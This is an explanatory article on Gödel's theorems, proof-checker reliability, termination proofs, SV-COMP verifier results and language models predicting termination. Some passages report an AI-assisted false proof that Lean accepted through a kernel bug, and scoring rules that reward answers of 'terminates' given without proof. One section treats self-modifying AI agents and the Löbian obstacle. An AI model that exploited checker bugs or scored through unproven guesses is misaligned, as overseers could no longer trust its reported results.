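For an engineer, a proof of independence could even be good news. Suppose that the specification says a program never crashes on a given input. If it did crash, any system with a little arithmetic could prove this, just as it can prove that a program halts. So if such a system can neither prove nor refute the claim, the program never crashes, and whoever establishes the independence has verified the program. An open problem offers no such comfort, since the program might crash tomorrow. (The argument doesn't work for termination on every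 input, because no finite run shows that a program will never stop.)

### Does incompleteness make proof checkers unreliable?

A proof checker is itself a program, and some people have worried that Gödel's theorem makes it untrustworthy. In one online forum dispute, a participant argued that any software capable of mathematics will encounter statements it cannot handle, and that it might then ignore them, hang, crash or even run an attacker's code. The participant said patching the software wouldn't help, because the patched system would have its own unprovable statement.

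Another participant replied that this confuses checking a proof with finding one. A proof checker takes a statement and a supposed proof and checks whether each step follows the rules. If the statement is unprovable, every supposed proof contains a mistake, and the checker rejects it like any other faulty proof. A program that searches for proofs may search forever, but that is no reason for it to crash. Gödel's argument assumes that a program can check proofs correctly. The reply is right. The point about patches is true but concerns only which theorems a system can prove.

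The second theorem does limit what a checker can establish about itself. In 2006 John Harrison used HOL Light, a proof assistant whose core is only a few hundred lines long, to verify a model of that core. Because of Gödel's theorem, he had to prove two separate results: that the logic is consistent without its axiom of infinity, and that the full logic is consistent given an extra axiom that provides a larger universe of sets. Candle, from 2022, is a version of HOL Light verified down to the machine code. Its developers did the proof in a related system, HOL4, and likewise had to assume that a sufficiently strong set theory has a model.

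This is a small loss. An inconsistent system could also prove its own consistency, so such a proof would be no evidence that a checker's logic is sound. Belief in the axioms needs other grounds, such as a century of mathematics without a contradiction. Logicians have sometimes trusted inconsistent systems, such as Per Martin-Löf's first type theory, from 1971, but an ordinary proof exposed that error. Verification can remove the risk that a checker applies its own rules incorrectly.

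Recent events suggest that this second risk is much larger. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, which Lean accepted. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that Lean's type theory had no flaw, but its kernel, the part that checks proofs, had failed to check certain arguments in definitions of data types. Anyone who sent a faulty definition directly to the kernel could prove a falsehood. Lean's normal input route would have caught the fault, so an honest user was unlikely to run into it. The developers had a fix ready one hour after receiving a minimal example.

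The false proof also passed an independent checker, nanoda, because of an unrelated bug. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, writes that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had let through. He compares keeping proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car that breaks down as well. De Moura answers that the proof needed a different bug in each of the two programs. The nanoda bug had already been fixed, and the false proof passed only a week-old version, so this case supports Paulson less than it first appears to. A third checker, lean4lean, contained a copy of the faulty part of Lean's kernel. Its author, Carneiro, is proving it correct but had not yet reached that part.

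Errors outside the kernel can mislead users too. Ilunga (2026), in *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, shows Lean displaying the tick marks for an accepted proof beside a nonsensical one that fits on one screen. The cause was a bug in a function for extracting pieces of text, which misbehaved when given an extremely large position. Ilunga's team found the bug while testing an AI model for code review.

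So the forum participant had reason to fear hostile input, though not because of Gödel's theorem. Lean's developers responded with more verification. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, presents con-leche, a kernel that Claude wrote in Lean and proved consistent under close human supervision. The proof assumes that the set theory in which it interprets Lean is consistent, as Gödel's second theorem requires. It rules out programming mistakes in the kernel itself without making the kernel slower, and con-leche checks all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in about 100 seconds. Compiler bugs could still undermine this guarantee, so the developers also provide a translation into Rust, with a proof that it follows the same algorithm. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) sensibly argues that a successful check is an important signal but that AI-written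 Lean code needs further tests.

### The Löbian obstacle

Gödel's second theorem does cause trouble for one kind of program, which so far exists mainly on paper. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff consider a program that acts only when it can prove in a formal system F that the action is safe. The program may also replace itself with an improved version that follows the same rule. The old version cannot foresee every proof the new one will find, so to approve the replacement it must prove in F the general principle that any action F proves safe is safe.

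Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb proved in 1955, rules this out. It states that F can prove "if F proves A, then A" only if F already proves A. To see why, suppose F proves "if F proves A, then A", and add the negation of A to F as an axiom. The enlarged system then proves that F does not prove A. But F fails to prove A exactly when the enlarged system is consistent, so the enlarged system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, it must be inconsistent, which means F proves A.

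If F could prove the general principle, it could prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones. The old version can still approve a successor that uses a weaker system, whose soundness F can prove. That successor must then choose an even weaker system for its own successor, and after finitely many generations nothing useful may be left. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff explored ways to avoid this decline. In one, each generation relies on a counter that is one lower than its predecessor's, but nobody has to set its starting value. They didn't regard any of them as a full solution.

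Adding an axiom, as Paulson suggests, allows one replacement but not an endless series. The old version could use F plus an axiom that F is sound, and so approve a successor that uses F. But the successor lacks the axiom, so it can't approve another version that uses F. This difficulty doesn't arise when people decide on each replacement, as Lean's developers do with their kernels, because they can supply the assumption of soundness each time.

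The designer can also keep one checker fixed and let everything around it change. The checker examines each proof, and once it has a proof that a particular action is safe, it doesn't need the general principle. Most proof assistants work this way. Users freely add new search methods, and the kernel checks the proofs those methods produce. The drawback is that the program can never improve the checker or act on a proof too long to check.

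Scott Garrabrant and colleagues took a different approach in *Logical Induction* (2016), using probability instead of proof. Their algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and refines them over time. It comes to trust its own later probabilities in a precise sense, without needing to prove that they are correct. But the algorithm is far too slow to run, and high confidence is weaker than the guarantee intended for the program in the 2013 paper.

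## How can a tool prove that a program halts if halting is undecidable?

A termination prover can prove that a program halts because it is allowed to answer "unknown" when it finds no proof. Turing's theorem implies that some programs will get that answer, but not how many.

Moshe Vardi recalls in *Solving the Unsolvable* (2011) that as a graduate student he saw unsolvability as an insurmountable wall. He therefore found it remarkable when Byron Cook, Andreas Podelski and Andrey Rybalchenko argued in 2011 that tools could still often prove that programs terminate. Their methods build on an idea of Turing's.

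### Ranking functions

In June 1949, thirteen years after his undecidability proof, Turing presented a three-page paper called *Checking a large routine* at a conference in Cambridge. It proves that a program for computing factorials by repeated addition stops and gives the right answer. To show that a program stops, Turing wanted the programmer to supply a quantity "asserted to decrease continually and vanish when the machine stops" (quoted in Schmitz 2014, *Complexity Bounds for Ordinal-Based Termination*). Somebody else could then check the assertion. This quantity is a ranking function, like the ordinal in Goodstein's argument.

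Turing's paper had little influence. Wiedijk (2016) reports in *A large routine* that Douglas Hartree, who was in the audience, objected to Turing's calling the proof inductive, which Wiedijk finds "clearly absurd". The printed version contained several transcription errors, according to the Turing Archive's *AMT/B/8*, and a corrected version appeared only in 1984.

Here is a loop whose ranking function takes a moment to find:

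```
x = input()
y = input()
while x > 0 and y > 0:
    if input() = 1:
        x = x - 1
        y = y + 1
    else:
        y = y - 1
```

The user types a new number on every pass and so chooses the branch. To prove termination, we have to show that no sequence of inputs keeps the loop going forever. The expression 2x + y falls by one on every pass, because the first branch takes 2 off 2x and adds 1 to y, while the second just takes 1 off y. Simpler expressions don't work as ranking functions, since x stays the same in the second branch, y rises in the first, and x + y stays the same in the first.

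For example, if x starts at 3 and y at 2, then 2x + y starts at 8. The loop continues only while both variables are at least 1, so 2x + y must be at least 3 at the start of each pass. The loop can therefore make at most six passes. Checking the two branches is enough to prove that all of the infinitely many possible runs halt.

A computer can find 2x + y by solving inequalities. Suppose the ranking function has the form ax + by. The first branch changes it by b − a and the second by −b, and both changes must be −1 or less. So b has to be at least 1 and a at least b + 1, and the smallest solution is b = 1 and a = 2. For larger loops, a result that Gyula Farkas published in 1902 turns the search into a linear programming problem, which computers solve efficiently. If the loop's conditions and steps are linear inequalities between rational variables, an algorithm can find a linear ranking function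 in polynomial time or establish that there is none. Ben-Amram, in *Ranking Functions for Linear-Constraint Loops*, describes this as perhaps the best-known result in the area, and several researchers discovered it independently.

Searching for linear ranking functions doesn't solve the halting problem, because a loop without one may still stop. Every program that always terminates has some ranking function, but Gasarch (2011) warns in *Proving Programs Terminate using Well-Founded Orderings, Ramsey's Theorem, and Matrices* that it may be contrived. For a program that takes no input while it runs, the number of steps left is a ranking function, but Schmitz notes that no algorithm can compute this number in general. So no method can find a ranking function for every terminating program. The search can use guesswork, a programmer's hint or a language model, because a proof depends only on checking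 the function it finds.

### When one number is not enough

Let us change one line of the loop, so that the first branch sets y to whatever the user types:

```
while x > 0 and y > 0:
    if input() = 1:
        x = x - 1
        y = input()
    else:
        y = y - 1
```

The quantity 2x + y no longer works, since the user can type a million. No ranking function whose values are whole numbers works. Suppose one did, and its value was k when x = 2 and y = 1. The user could then choose the first branch and type k, which makes x = 1 and y = k. The ranking function must have fallen, so its value is now less than k. But the user can choose the second branch k times in a row, and the value has to fall each time. A whole number less than k can't fall k times without going below 0.

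The loop still always stops. The user can choose the first branch only finitely often, because x falls each time and never rises. Between these choices, y can fall only finitely often. The ranking function is therefore the pair (x, y) in lexicographic order, which compares x first and uses y only to break ties. Going from (2, 1) to (1, 1000000) counts as a fall. The pair corresponds to the ordinal ω·x + y. Gasarch uses the same method for a loop with four variables, in which each of three branches lowers one variable and raises the next by an unknown amount.

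On a real machine, one number is enough. If y is a 64-bit number, it is less than 2^64, so 2^64·x + y decreases in both branches. In 1949, Turing gave his factorial program both forms, an ordinal and a single large integer based on 40-bit words. The pair is simpler to work with and doesn't depend on the word size.

A ranking function shows that a program stops, but not that it stops soon. Schmitz gives this example:

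```
while x >= 0 and y > 0:
    if x > 0:
        x = x - 1
        n = 2 * n
    else:
        x = n
        y = y - 1
        n = 2 * n
```

The pair (y, x) decreases on every pass, so the loop always terminates. If all three variables start at 3, it takes 805,306,398 passes, which a computer could complete if it had enough memory to store the enormous value of n. If y starts at 4 instead, the number of passes has more than 240 million digits. An engineer who needs an answer by a deadline must also prove a bound on the running time.

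### Several quantities at once

To use a lexicographic pair, a tool must find the right quantities and put them in the right order. Finding such a single ranking function is difficult for a large program with nested loops. A disjunctive termination argument avoids this problem by using an unordered list of quantities. For both input-driven loops above, the list is x and y, and the claim is "x has fallen or y has fallen".

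It isn't enough for this claim to hold on each pass. Consider a loop that lowers x and raises y in one branch, and raises x and lowers y in the other:

```
while x > 0 and y > 0:
    if input() = 1:
        x = x - 1
        y = y + 1
    else:
        x = x + 1
        y = y - 1
```

One of the variables falls on every pass. But if x and y both start at 5 and the user alternates between the branches, they are back at 5 after two passes, and the loop can continue forever. The claim that one of them falls must therefore hold from the start to the end of any sequence of passes, however long, and here it fails for a sequence of two.

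It does hold for the earlier loops. If any pass in a sequence takes the first branch, x has fallen, because nothing raises it. If every pass takes the second branch, y has fallen.

The proof that this stronger condition guarantees termination uses a theorem that Frank Ramsey published in 1930. Suppose that a loop ran forever although the condition held. We label each pair of moments in the run "x" if x is lower at the later moment, and "y" otherwise. The condition ensures that y is lower at the later moment in every pair labeled "y". By Ramsey's theorem, if we label all pairs from an infinite list using finitely many labels, the list has an infinite part in which all pairs share a label. If that label is "x", then x falls from each of these moments to the next, forever. A whole number that stays above 0 can't do this, and the same reasoning applies to y. Gasarch points out that the argument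 doesn't need the full strength of Ramsey's theorem.

### Guessing, checking and refining

Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko, in *Termination Proofs for Systems Code*, describe a tool called Terminator that finds these lists automatically. It starts with an empty list and repeatedly looks for a sequence of passes that the list doesn't cover. To do this, it adds some bookkeeping to the program. With both x and y on the list, the first loop becomes, in simplified form:

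```
saved = false
while x > 0 and y > 0:
    if saved:
        assert x < old_x or y < old_y
    else if input() = 1:
        old_x = x
        old_y = y
        saved = true
    (the original body of the loop)
```

The additional input decides when the new code stores the values of x and y. On every later pass, the code asserts that at least one of them is lower than its stored value. A proof that the assertion holds for all inputs therefore covers every starting point and every number of passes. Terminator gives the modified program to an existing tool for proving that assertions never fail.

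If the assertion can fail, the checker returns a path to the failure. The path consists of a stem, which leads from the start of the program to a place in the loop, and a cycle, which leads from there back to the same place. Terminator then searches for a ranking function for a much simpler program that only repeats this cycle.

For the first loop, the list starts empty, so any pass is a counterexample, and the checker might return one through the first branch. Repeating that branch lowers x each time, so Terminator adds x to the list. The checker then finds a pass through the second branch that doesn't lower x. Repeating that branch lowers y, so Terminator adds y. The third check finds no counterexample, which completes the proof.

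A useless guess does little harm, because an extra quantity on the list only gives the assertion another way to hold, and the argument remains valid as long as that quantity can't fall forever. So the tool can collect ranking functions from individual paths without knowing which of them the final proof will need. The difficult part is the check, which took nearly all of Terminator's time. Earlier methods had a hard search followed by an easy check of single steps.

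The process can fail in several ways. Proving that an assertion never fails is undecidable, so the checker may run out of time. The tool may also keep making new guesses forever, with each one failing on another counterexample. Or it may find no ranking function for a cycle, either because the cycle can repeat forever or because its ranking function is of a kind the tool can't find. When Terminator found no ranking function, it reported the path as a possible bug for a person to judge.

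### What Terminator found in Windows drivers

An operating system controls hardware through programs called device drivers. Windows calls a driver's functions and waits for them to return, so an endless loop in one can make a device or the whole computer stop responding. In 2006 Cook and colleagues reported running Terminator on the 23 drivers that Microsoft used to test its driver verification tool. The drivers ranged from about 1,000 to 35,000 lines of code.

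Terminator found eight bugs that Windows developers confirmed, in seven of the drivers. One was in a function that reads data from a serial port, which amounts to this:

```
received = 0
while received < wanted:
    ask another driver for one byte
    if the request failed or timed out:  return
    received = received + number of bytes delivered
```

The obvious ranking function is the number of bytes still missing, and it falls as long as each successful request delivers a byte. But if the other driver reports success and delivers nothing, `received` stays the same, and the loop can repeat forever. Terminator's counterexample was a path of 2,531 steps through the code. Testing would reveal this bug only if the tester happened to have a second driver that misbehaved this way.

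The tool also gave 65 false alarms, about eight for every real bug. It gave no warnings for seven drivers. Twenty of the drivers took 70 minutes or less each, but the other three took more than a day, and the slowest took about 44 hours.

Most of the false alarms concerned loops that walk along a linked list, a chain of records in which each one gives the location of the next. The number of records left falls with each step, but Terminator could only build ranking functions from numbers in the program, and the length of the list wasn't one of them. Such a loop runs forever if the chain leads back to itself, so a proof that it halts must also rule that out. Later tools add a variable that tracks the list's length. Other false alarms came from operations on individual bits, which Terminator represented only roughly. Cook and colleagues report that the drivers' developers could easily recognise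 most of the false alarms.

The failures came from common programming techniques that the tool handled poorly, and none of the listed causes involved a program like Turing's contrary one. Better engineering removed many of these causes. Fifteen years later, *Termination Analysis without the Tears* (2021) still classed Terminator among the tools that apply widely but offer weak guarantees about when they will succeed. Algorithms with strong guarantees, such as the search for linear ranking functions, work only for limited kinds of loop.

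### Abstract interpretation

Terminator goes back for more detail whenever a proof attempt fails. Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, instead fixes the level of detail in advance. The tool runs the program on descriptions of values, such as "between 0 and 10", rather than on the values themselves. Each description must include every value that could occur at that point in the program, and may include others that can't. If none of the described values causes an error, no real run can cause one.

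Take a loop that counts in twos:

```
i = 0
while i < 1000000:
    i = i + 2
```

Suppose the tool describes i by a range of possible values. At the top of the loop, the range is 0 at first, then 0 to 2 after one pass, then 0 to 4. Following every pass would take half a million rounds, so after a few rounds the tool tries a range with no upper limit, a step called widening. It then checks that the new range is stable, which it is because adding 2 to a number that is at least 0 gives another such number. Each end of a range can jump to infinity only once, so the analysis of such a loop always finishes, even if the loop runs forever.

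The tool can now narrow the range by using the loop's condition. Inside the loop, i is at most 999,999, so after the addition it is at most 1,000,001. In fact i is always even and never exceeds 1,000,000, but a range can't express that a number is even. If the program then uses i as a position in an array that ends at 1,000,000, the tool warns of an error that can't happen. Adding "even" and "odd" to the descriptions would remove this false alarm. But a tool that tracks more facts takes longer to run, and there will always be other facts it doesn't track.

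The same kind of approximation works for termination. Consider this loop, in which z is a whole number that the user may change on each pass:

```
while x > 0:
    z = input()
    x = x - z*z - 1
```

A square is never negative, so x falls by at least 1 on each pass. But many termination provers handle multiplication of variables poorly, so they replace `z*z` with an arbitrary number. The altered program can do everything the original can and more, so a proof that it terminates would also cover the original. No such proof exists here, because the arbitrary number could be −5, which would make x rise. The tool therefore returns "unknown", even though the original loop always stops.

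Abstract interpretation can also produce a whole disjunctive argument at once. The tool analyses the program with the stored values `old_x` and `old_y`, and works out how they can relate to the current values after any number of passes. For the first loop in this section, it might find that either x has fallen, or x has not risen and y has fallen. It then looks for a ranking function for each case. This is faster than refining from counterexamples, and the analysis always finishes. However, if it doesn't prove termination, the tool has usually discarded too much detail to tell whether the program can run forever, so it can only answer "unknown".

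An approximation is sound only if it includes everything the real machine can do, and mathematical integers don't always meet this condition. The loop `while x >= 0: x = x - 1` terminates for mathematical integers, since x eventually reaches −1. But if x is an unsigned 32-bit number, as programmers sometimes make it by mistake, subtracting 1 from 0 gives 4,294,967,295, and the loop never stops. A tool that reasons about mathematical integers would wrongly report that the loop terminates, so a sound verifier has to model the machine's actual arithmetic.

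### Languages that require termination

Proof assistants such as Lean and Coq make the programmer responsible for showing that a program halts. They normally accept a function that calls itself only with a proof that the calls eventually end.

Proof assistants such as Lean require ordinary functions to terminate because an endless loop could otherwise count as a proof. In Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof of it is a value of that type. Most programming languages would accept a function that is declared to return a value of any type you like but only calls itself. Such a function would never return. The Lean blog post *Recursive Definitions in Lean* (Breitner, 2025) shows that if Lean accepted it as an ordinary function, one could use it to prove 1 = 0. The post also explains that Lean's logic has no recursive functions, so the system has to translate each one into a form the logic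 supports.

The translation is easy if every call is on a smaller piece of the input. A function that adds up a list, for instance, can take the first number and call itself on the rest of the list. *Termination and Well-Founded Recursion*, an article for programmers, says that this covers most everyday programming, but not binary search or Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor:

```
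gcd(a, b):
    if b = 0:  return a
    else:      return gcd(b, a mod b)
```

Here `a mod b` is the remainder when we divide a by b. Starting from 48 and 18, the function calls itself on 18 and 12, then 12 and 6, then 6 and 0, and returns 6. The second number is a ranking function, because a remainder is always smaller than the number we divided by. But it isn't a piece of the original input the way the rest of a list is, so Lean needs an arithmetic proof that it gets smaller.

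Lean first searches by itself for a quantity that falls at each call, according to the Lean reference manual. If it fails to find one, the programmer can name a quantity and prove that it falls. The article warns that the error message at this point is "rarely helpful the first time you see it". Proving things about the function later also takes more work. Lean's *Well-Founded Recursion* explains that Lean typically can't replace a call with its result just by unfolding the definition, so the user has to invoke the function's equations explicitly. The compiled program is the same either way, so it doesn't run any slower.

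Programmers who can't or don't want to prove termination can mark a function as `partial`. Lean will compile and run it, but treats it as a black box in proofs, so almost nothing can be proved about its results. Lean only requires that the function's return type have at least one value, which stops anyone from using the function to prove 1 = 0. Lean's *Recursive Definitions* also describes `unsafe` functions, which have even fewer restrictions, but any definition that refers to one must also be marked `unsafe`. Someone who wants to experiment with the Collatz sequence can write the program in Lean without first proving that it always stops.

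No language of this kind can accept every function that always stops. Suppose a computer can check which definitions the language accepts, and all accepted functions always stop. The computer can then list all the accepted functions from whole numbers to whole numbers as f₀, f₁, f₂, … Define a new function that takes n, runs fₙ on n, and adds 1. It always stops, but it differs from each fₙ on the input n, so it isn't on the list.

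Computing this function requires an interpreter that can run every program in the language. Unlike most examples in impossibility proofs, such an interpreter is something a programmer might naturally want, but marking it as `partial` is usually acceptable. Programs that are meant to run forever, such as web servers, are a more common exception. Their developers can still prove that the function handling each request always returns, and put only the outer loop in a `partial` function.

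## How well do automatic verifiers do on real code?

Automatic verifiers now solve most termination problems for small C programs, but even the best tool leaves more than half of the tasks on operating-system and firmware code unsolved. The main evidence comes from the Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP), which has compared tools on a shared collection of programs every year since 2012.

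### The competition

*Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports on the fifteenth edition, which had 36,402 tasks for C programs. Each task consists of a program, a property and the expected answer. The property might be that the program always terminates, never calls a certain error function, uses memory safely, or never overflows a signed integer. A tool gets 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per task.

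A tool earns 2 points for correctly reporting that a property holds and 1 point for correctly reporting a violation. It loses 32 points for declaring a faulty program correct and 16 for a false alarm. An "unknown", a crash or a timeout scores 0. A guess of either kind therefore raises the expected score only if its chance of being right is above 16/17, or about 94%.

A tool that reports a violation must supply a witness, a description of the faulty run that a second tool can confirm. For termination, the faulty run never ends, so the witness describes a path into a cycle. A tool that answers "terminates" earns full points without a confirmed proof, because very few tools can check such proofs yet.

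The leading tools rarely give wrong answers. UAutomizer, the overall winner, solved 16,550 tasks and got 10 wrong. CPAchecker solved 21,632 and got 4 wrong, but came second because the scoring gives each group of tasks equal weight, regardless of its size.

### Where the tools succeed

The C tasks fall into six groups:

| Group | Tasks | Winner | Score | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination | 2,146 | PROTON | 3,368 | 3,734 |
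| Integer overflow | 8,218 | UParalizer | 11,049 | 13,281 |
| Concurrency | 3,124 | Deagle | 4,630 | 5,656 |
| Memory safety | 4,145 | Symbiotic | 4,738 | 6,529 |
| Never reaching an error | 14,375 | CPAchecker | 12,866 | 23,331 |
| Systems code | 4,394 | Mopsa | 2,746 | 7,140 |

PROTON earned 90% of the available points for termination, the problem that Turing's theorem is usually taken to make unsolvable. It solved 1,780 of the tasks and answered another 162 correctly, but no second tool confirmed its witnesses for those. It made one mistake. The tasks it solved took about 45 seconds each on average, so few can have come close to the time limit.

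The systems code group comes from real software such as Linux drivers, and Mopsa won it with only 38% of the points, an average over sixteen very different subgroups. In the detailed SV-COMP (2026) results, Mopsa earned 3,456 of 4,440 points for proving that Linux drivers never reach an error. It earned only 26 of 231 for memory safety in coreutils, the basic Linux commands such as `ls` and `cp`, and that was the best score of any tool. On 836 tasks from Intel's TDX module, which is security firmware, Mopsa scored 0, and the best tool, CPAchecker, scored 71 out of 1,014.

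A verifier that does well on one kind of program may do poorly on another, even when it is checking the same property. On the systems code's 215 termination tasks from Linux drivers, UAutomizer scored 201 out of a possible 257 and PROTON scored 37. On 32 termination tasks from uthash, a library for storing and looking up data, PROTON scored 54 out of 64 and UAutomizer scored 0. So an engineer who chose a termination prover by its overall rank could easily choose the wrong one for their code.

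### Why tools fail

Some failures come from limits that a tool's developers chose. *PROTON* (Metta and colleagues, 2024) looks for endless loops. Like Terminator, it adds code that saves the program's state during one pass of a loop, but it checks whether exactly the same state can come back, in which case the loop can run forever. The 2024 version followed a loop for at most 1,000 passes and searched for at most two minutes. A loop that counts through all the values of a 32-bit number returns to its first state only after about four billion passes, so this search would miss it.

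Pointers make verification harder because the tool has to track which parts of memory a program can reach, as well as the numbers stored there. UAutomizer earned 393 of 501 points on termination tasks about loops and recursion, but only 168 of 390 on tasks about data structures linked by pointers. CPAchecker earned 288 points on the first group and 5 on the second. AProVE did better than both on the pointer tasks, with 286 points. According to Lommen and Giesl's *AProVE (KoAT + LoAT)*, the tool first translates the C program into a system of steps between integer values, then tries to prove that the system terminates.

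In concurrent programs, several threads run at once and their steps can interleave in many orders. Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways. Deagle and some other specialised tools handle most of the competition's concurrent programs well, but nearly all tools did poorly on a selection of 66 difficult ones sponsored by Huawei. Dartagnan scored 71 of 123 points and Goblint 34, and no other tool that entered the whole selection scored more than 3.

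The best account of failures on industrial code is *A Case Study in Firmware Verification* (Beyer, Chien and colleagues, 2026). Firmware is low-level software that controls hardware directly. The study covers the TDX module, which protects virtual machines from the software that hosts them and has to reject bad requests from outside. Beyer and colleagues derived 418 tasks from 22 of the module's functions, without modifying the firmware's code, and ran six well-known tools with an hour and 30 gigabytes of memory per task. Between them, the tools solved 59% of the tasks. Klee solved 237 and CBMC 117, while CPAchecker, UAutomizer and Mopsa solved none.

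The firmware makes heavy use of unions, a C feature that lets the same memory hold values of different types. UAutomizer couldn't read files with nested, unnamed unions, so it didn't analyse any of the tasks. CPAchecker failed to read 141 tasks for a similar reason, and crashed or ran out of time on the rest. ESBMC crashed on 264 tasks. Mopsa could read every file, but it either timed out or finished with the answer "unknown".

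Library functions were another obstacle. Verifiers usually replace common functions, such as `memcpy` for copying memory, with simplified models. Firmware can't rely on the standard library, so its programmers write their own versions, often partly in assembly language. The tools don't recognise these versions and have to analyse the code itself.

Much of the difficulty came from the test harnesses rather than the functions under test. To check a function on its own, an engineer writes a harness, a small program that sets up the memory the function expects, calls it and checks the result. The harness has to fill that memory with arbitrary values so that the proof covers every possible starting state. The six tools together solved 41 tasks when the harness filled memory one byte at a time, 2 when it did so one field at a time, and 245 when it used the tools' own built-in commands for the purpose.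 The built-in commands handle a whole data structure in one step, whereas the other methods can require very long loops.

This also helps explain the poor TDX scores in the competition. The tasks used a new standard command for filling memory. The study had inspired this command, but none of the six tools supported it at the time of the study. CBMC scored 0 in the competition, where an older version ran with a quarter of the time and half the memory.

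### What does a timeout show?

Crashes and unreadable files clearly don't come from Turing's theorem, but timeouts are harder to interpret. A tool that is still running after 15 minutes may have been a second away from an answer, working through an enormous number of states, or making one failed guess after another and never going to stop. The competition records the same result in all three cases.

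A later success can show that a timeout was avoidable. In an example from Beyer and colleagues, a verification task for a TDX function that must reject invalid input remained unsolved after an hour. After they removed the code that didn't matter for the property, a tool solved the task in seconds. Similarly, when UAutomizer solves a driver task that PROTON can't, PROTON's failure is due to its method. But if no tool has ever solved a task, we can't tell from a timeout whether a better tool could. These results therefore can't rule out undecidability as a cause of some failures.

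Competition results can't show that undecidability does play a part either. Turing's theorem doesn't identify any program on which all tools must fail. Every scored task comes with an expected answer, so somebody must already have reason to believe that the program has the property or lacks it. That rules out programs like the Goldbach one, whose correct answer nobody knows. If undecidability ever caused trouble in ordinary code, the competition would tend to leave out the clearest cases.

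One could learn more by sorting the failures by cause. Beyer and Strejček (2026) make the output of every tool public in *Results of the 15th Intl. Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP 2026)*.

### Language models as termination predictors

Language models can also predict whether a program terminates. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) gave several models the 2,328 termination tasks from the 2025 competition and had each model answer every task 20 times. In their main test, they randomly drew ten of each model's answers to each task, accepted the verdict only if all ten agreed, and otherwise recorded "unknown".

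GPT-5 scored 3,520 points this way and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3,448, which would have put them second and third, behind PROTON and ahead of UAutomizer. These scores can't be compared with those of 2026, because the tasks have changed. Abstaining greatly improved the weaker models' scores. Qwen3-32B rose from 225 with single answers to 2,895 with the agreement rule, and GPT-4o rose from −5,145 to 546. The comparison with the verifiers isn't quite fair, since the models used far more computation and didn't run under competition conditions.

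The models were much better at predicting endless loops than at demonstrating them. Only about 41% of the correct "doesn't terminate" answers from GPT-5 and Claude came with a witness that UAutomizer could confirm. Most of the rejected witnesses had the right format but described a run that the checker didn't accept. Part of the problem is the format, which requires a detailed graph of states and steps. Sultan and colleagues also tried a simpler format, in which the model states exactly which inputs make the program run forever, such as "x is negative and y is 0". Claude got this exactly right on the first attempt 87% of the time for 40 short programs, and 77% of the time for 40 others whose conditions involved products or squares.

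The models didn't have to give any evidence when they answered "terminates". A model that is right 98% of the time can score well without proving anything, because the scoring rewards guesses that are right more than 94% of the time. The same concern applies to PROTON, which falls back on "high-confidence" checks from another tool, VeriFuzz, when it finds no endless loop, according to Sultan and colleagues. Neither score measures how many programs have been proved to terminate.

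Sultan and colleagues think it unlikely that the models simply memorised the answers, which are public. Renaming the functions and variables didn't lower the scores, and the models also did well with the new witness format, for which no answers existed online. But renaming leaves a program's structure intact, and the researchers left tests with more thorough rewriting to future work. Scores fell as programs got longer, and GPT-5's errors were concentrated in programs with several threads.

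Both leading models are more than a year old, and much stronger ones have replaced them. Models have since written very long machine-checked proofs, so the 41% figure probably understates what current models can do. Better models won't fix the scoring problem, though, as long as an answer of "terminates" needs no proof.

### Do the tasks represent real code?

Only 12% of the C tasks belong to the systems-code group, and more than half of those come from Linux drivers. Juliet, a collection of small artificial programs that demonstrate common bugs and their corrections, supplies 26% of the C tasks. CPAchecker earned all 4,709 points for memory safety in Juliet but only 6 of 231 in coreutils. A tool's average over the whole competition is therefore a weak predictor of how it will do on a particular piece of software.

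The programs are also fairly short. Half of the termination tasks that Sultan and colleagues used have at most about 6,000 tokens, or several hundred lines, and each task is a single self-contained file. Real projects spread their code over many files and call libraries whose source may not be available. Sultan and colleagues argue that the competition still resembles natural verification problems more closely than competitions for SAT solvers or planning programs do, because it has grown through community contributions. But they think the real test is continuous use on previously unseen code.

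Developers can run their tools on the competition's public tasks, inspect the results and submit improved versions, so the tools have usually been tested on the tasks before the final. The organisers carried out 7.5 million such runs before the 2026 final. Scores on long-established tasks therefore probably overstate how well the tools would do on unfamiliar code. The TDX scores may understate it, because most of those tasks were new in 2026 and developers can fix some of the causes of failure, such as missing support for unions.

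The scoring doesn't measure usefulness either. Infer, which Facebook developed to warn its programmers about likely bugs, scored −131,447 in the category that tests whether a program can reach an error. Heavy penalties for wrong answers make sense for a tool meant to deliver proofs, but a programmer may accept some false alarms in exchange for quick warnings about real bugs.

Engineers can also make a program easier to verify. The TDX study took ten to twelve person-months, much of it spent on harnesses and on models of the hardware. Intel's *From Benchmarks to Proofs* describes a parallel project with Princeton University that verifies longer sequences of operations by proving each piece correct on the assumption that the others behave as specified. ETAPS (2025), the organisation behind a group of European software conferences, describes a similar approach with CBMC, in which developers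 write a "unit proof" for one part of the program and store it with the code. CBMC checks the proof again after every change. Each proof covers all possible inputs, but only up to a fixed number of passes through each loop. CBMC will miss a bug that needs more passes, unless it can also show that the loop never exceeds that limit.

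## Are most programs easy to decide?

Competition results show how tools do on one collection of programs. Theorists have asked more broadly what share of all possible programs of a given size an algorithm can settle. For one common kind of Turing machine, the share approaches 100% as the machines get larger, even for the halting problem. But small changes to the machine or the programming language can reverse this result, and random programs have little in common with the ones people write.

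### Measuring "most"

There are infinitely many programs, so "most programs" needs a definition. The usual one is based on the share of programs of size n that have some feature. If this share approaches a limit as n grows, the limit is the feature's asymptotic density. Similarly, about half of the whole numbers up to n are even, so the even numbers have density 1/2. Only about √n of them are perfect squares, so the squares have density 0. A set is called generic if its density is 1 and negligible if its density is 0.

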